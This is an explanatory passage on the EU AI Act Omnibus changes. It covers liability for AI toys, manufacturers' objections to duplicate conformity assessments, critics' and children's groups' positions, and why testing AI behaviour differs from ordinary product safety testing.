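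The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test updates that no regulator will examine. That threat is weaker for toys. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a frightening conversation that leaves no diagnosable condition would not support a claim. To sue, parents would also have to know what the toy had told their child.

### The objection about duplicate assessments

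Manufacturers have objected that they must assess the same product twice, once under its own safety law and once under the AI Act. The Omnibus partly addresses this objection. Its preamble states that the AI Act and the machinery rules may overlap, which is one reason machinery moved to Section B. For products in Section A, a single conformity assessment covers both sets of requirements. The Commission must also specify, by August 2, 2027, where existing product law provides enough protection to limit particular AI Act duties.

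Some critics wanted a more thorough revision. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, and argues that the EU has only gained time. A European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2026) describes a planned "European product act" that would also revise the general framework of product rules on which many of these assessments depend.

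Children's and consumer groups opposed weakening the Act. In February 2026, more than 80 organisations and experts urged the European Parliament to keep its protections for children in the final text, in a letter published by the children's rights network Eurochild (2026). 5Rights says consumer groups also resisted the attempt to remove toys from the high-risk class. It fears that the narrower definition will undermine the new toy safety rules.

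The Omnibus's own preamble supports their side. It lists risks that the AI Act adds to those covered by ordinary product law, including unpredictable behaviour, bias and vulnerability to attack. Measuring carbon monoxide from a gas oven does not show how its assistant interprets "turn it up a bit", so testing the assistant does not duplicate the gas test. But the manufacturers are right that filing two sets of documents about the same oven would be wasteful, and one should be enough. From 2030, a toymaker may also have to examine the same conversations under both toy law and the AI Act. It should be able to test them once and use the results for both.
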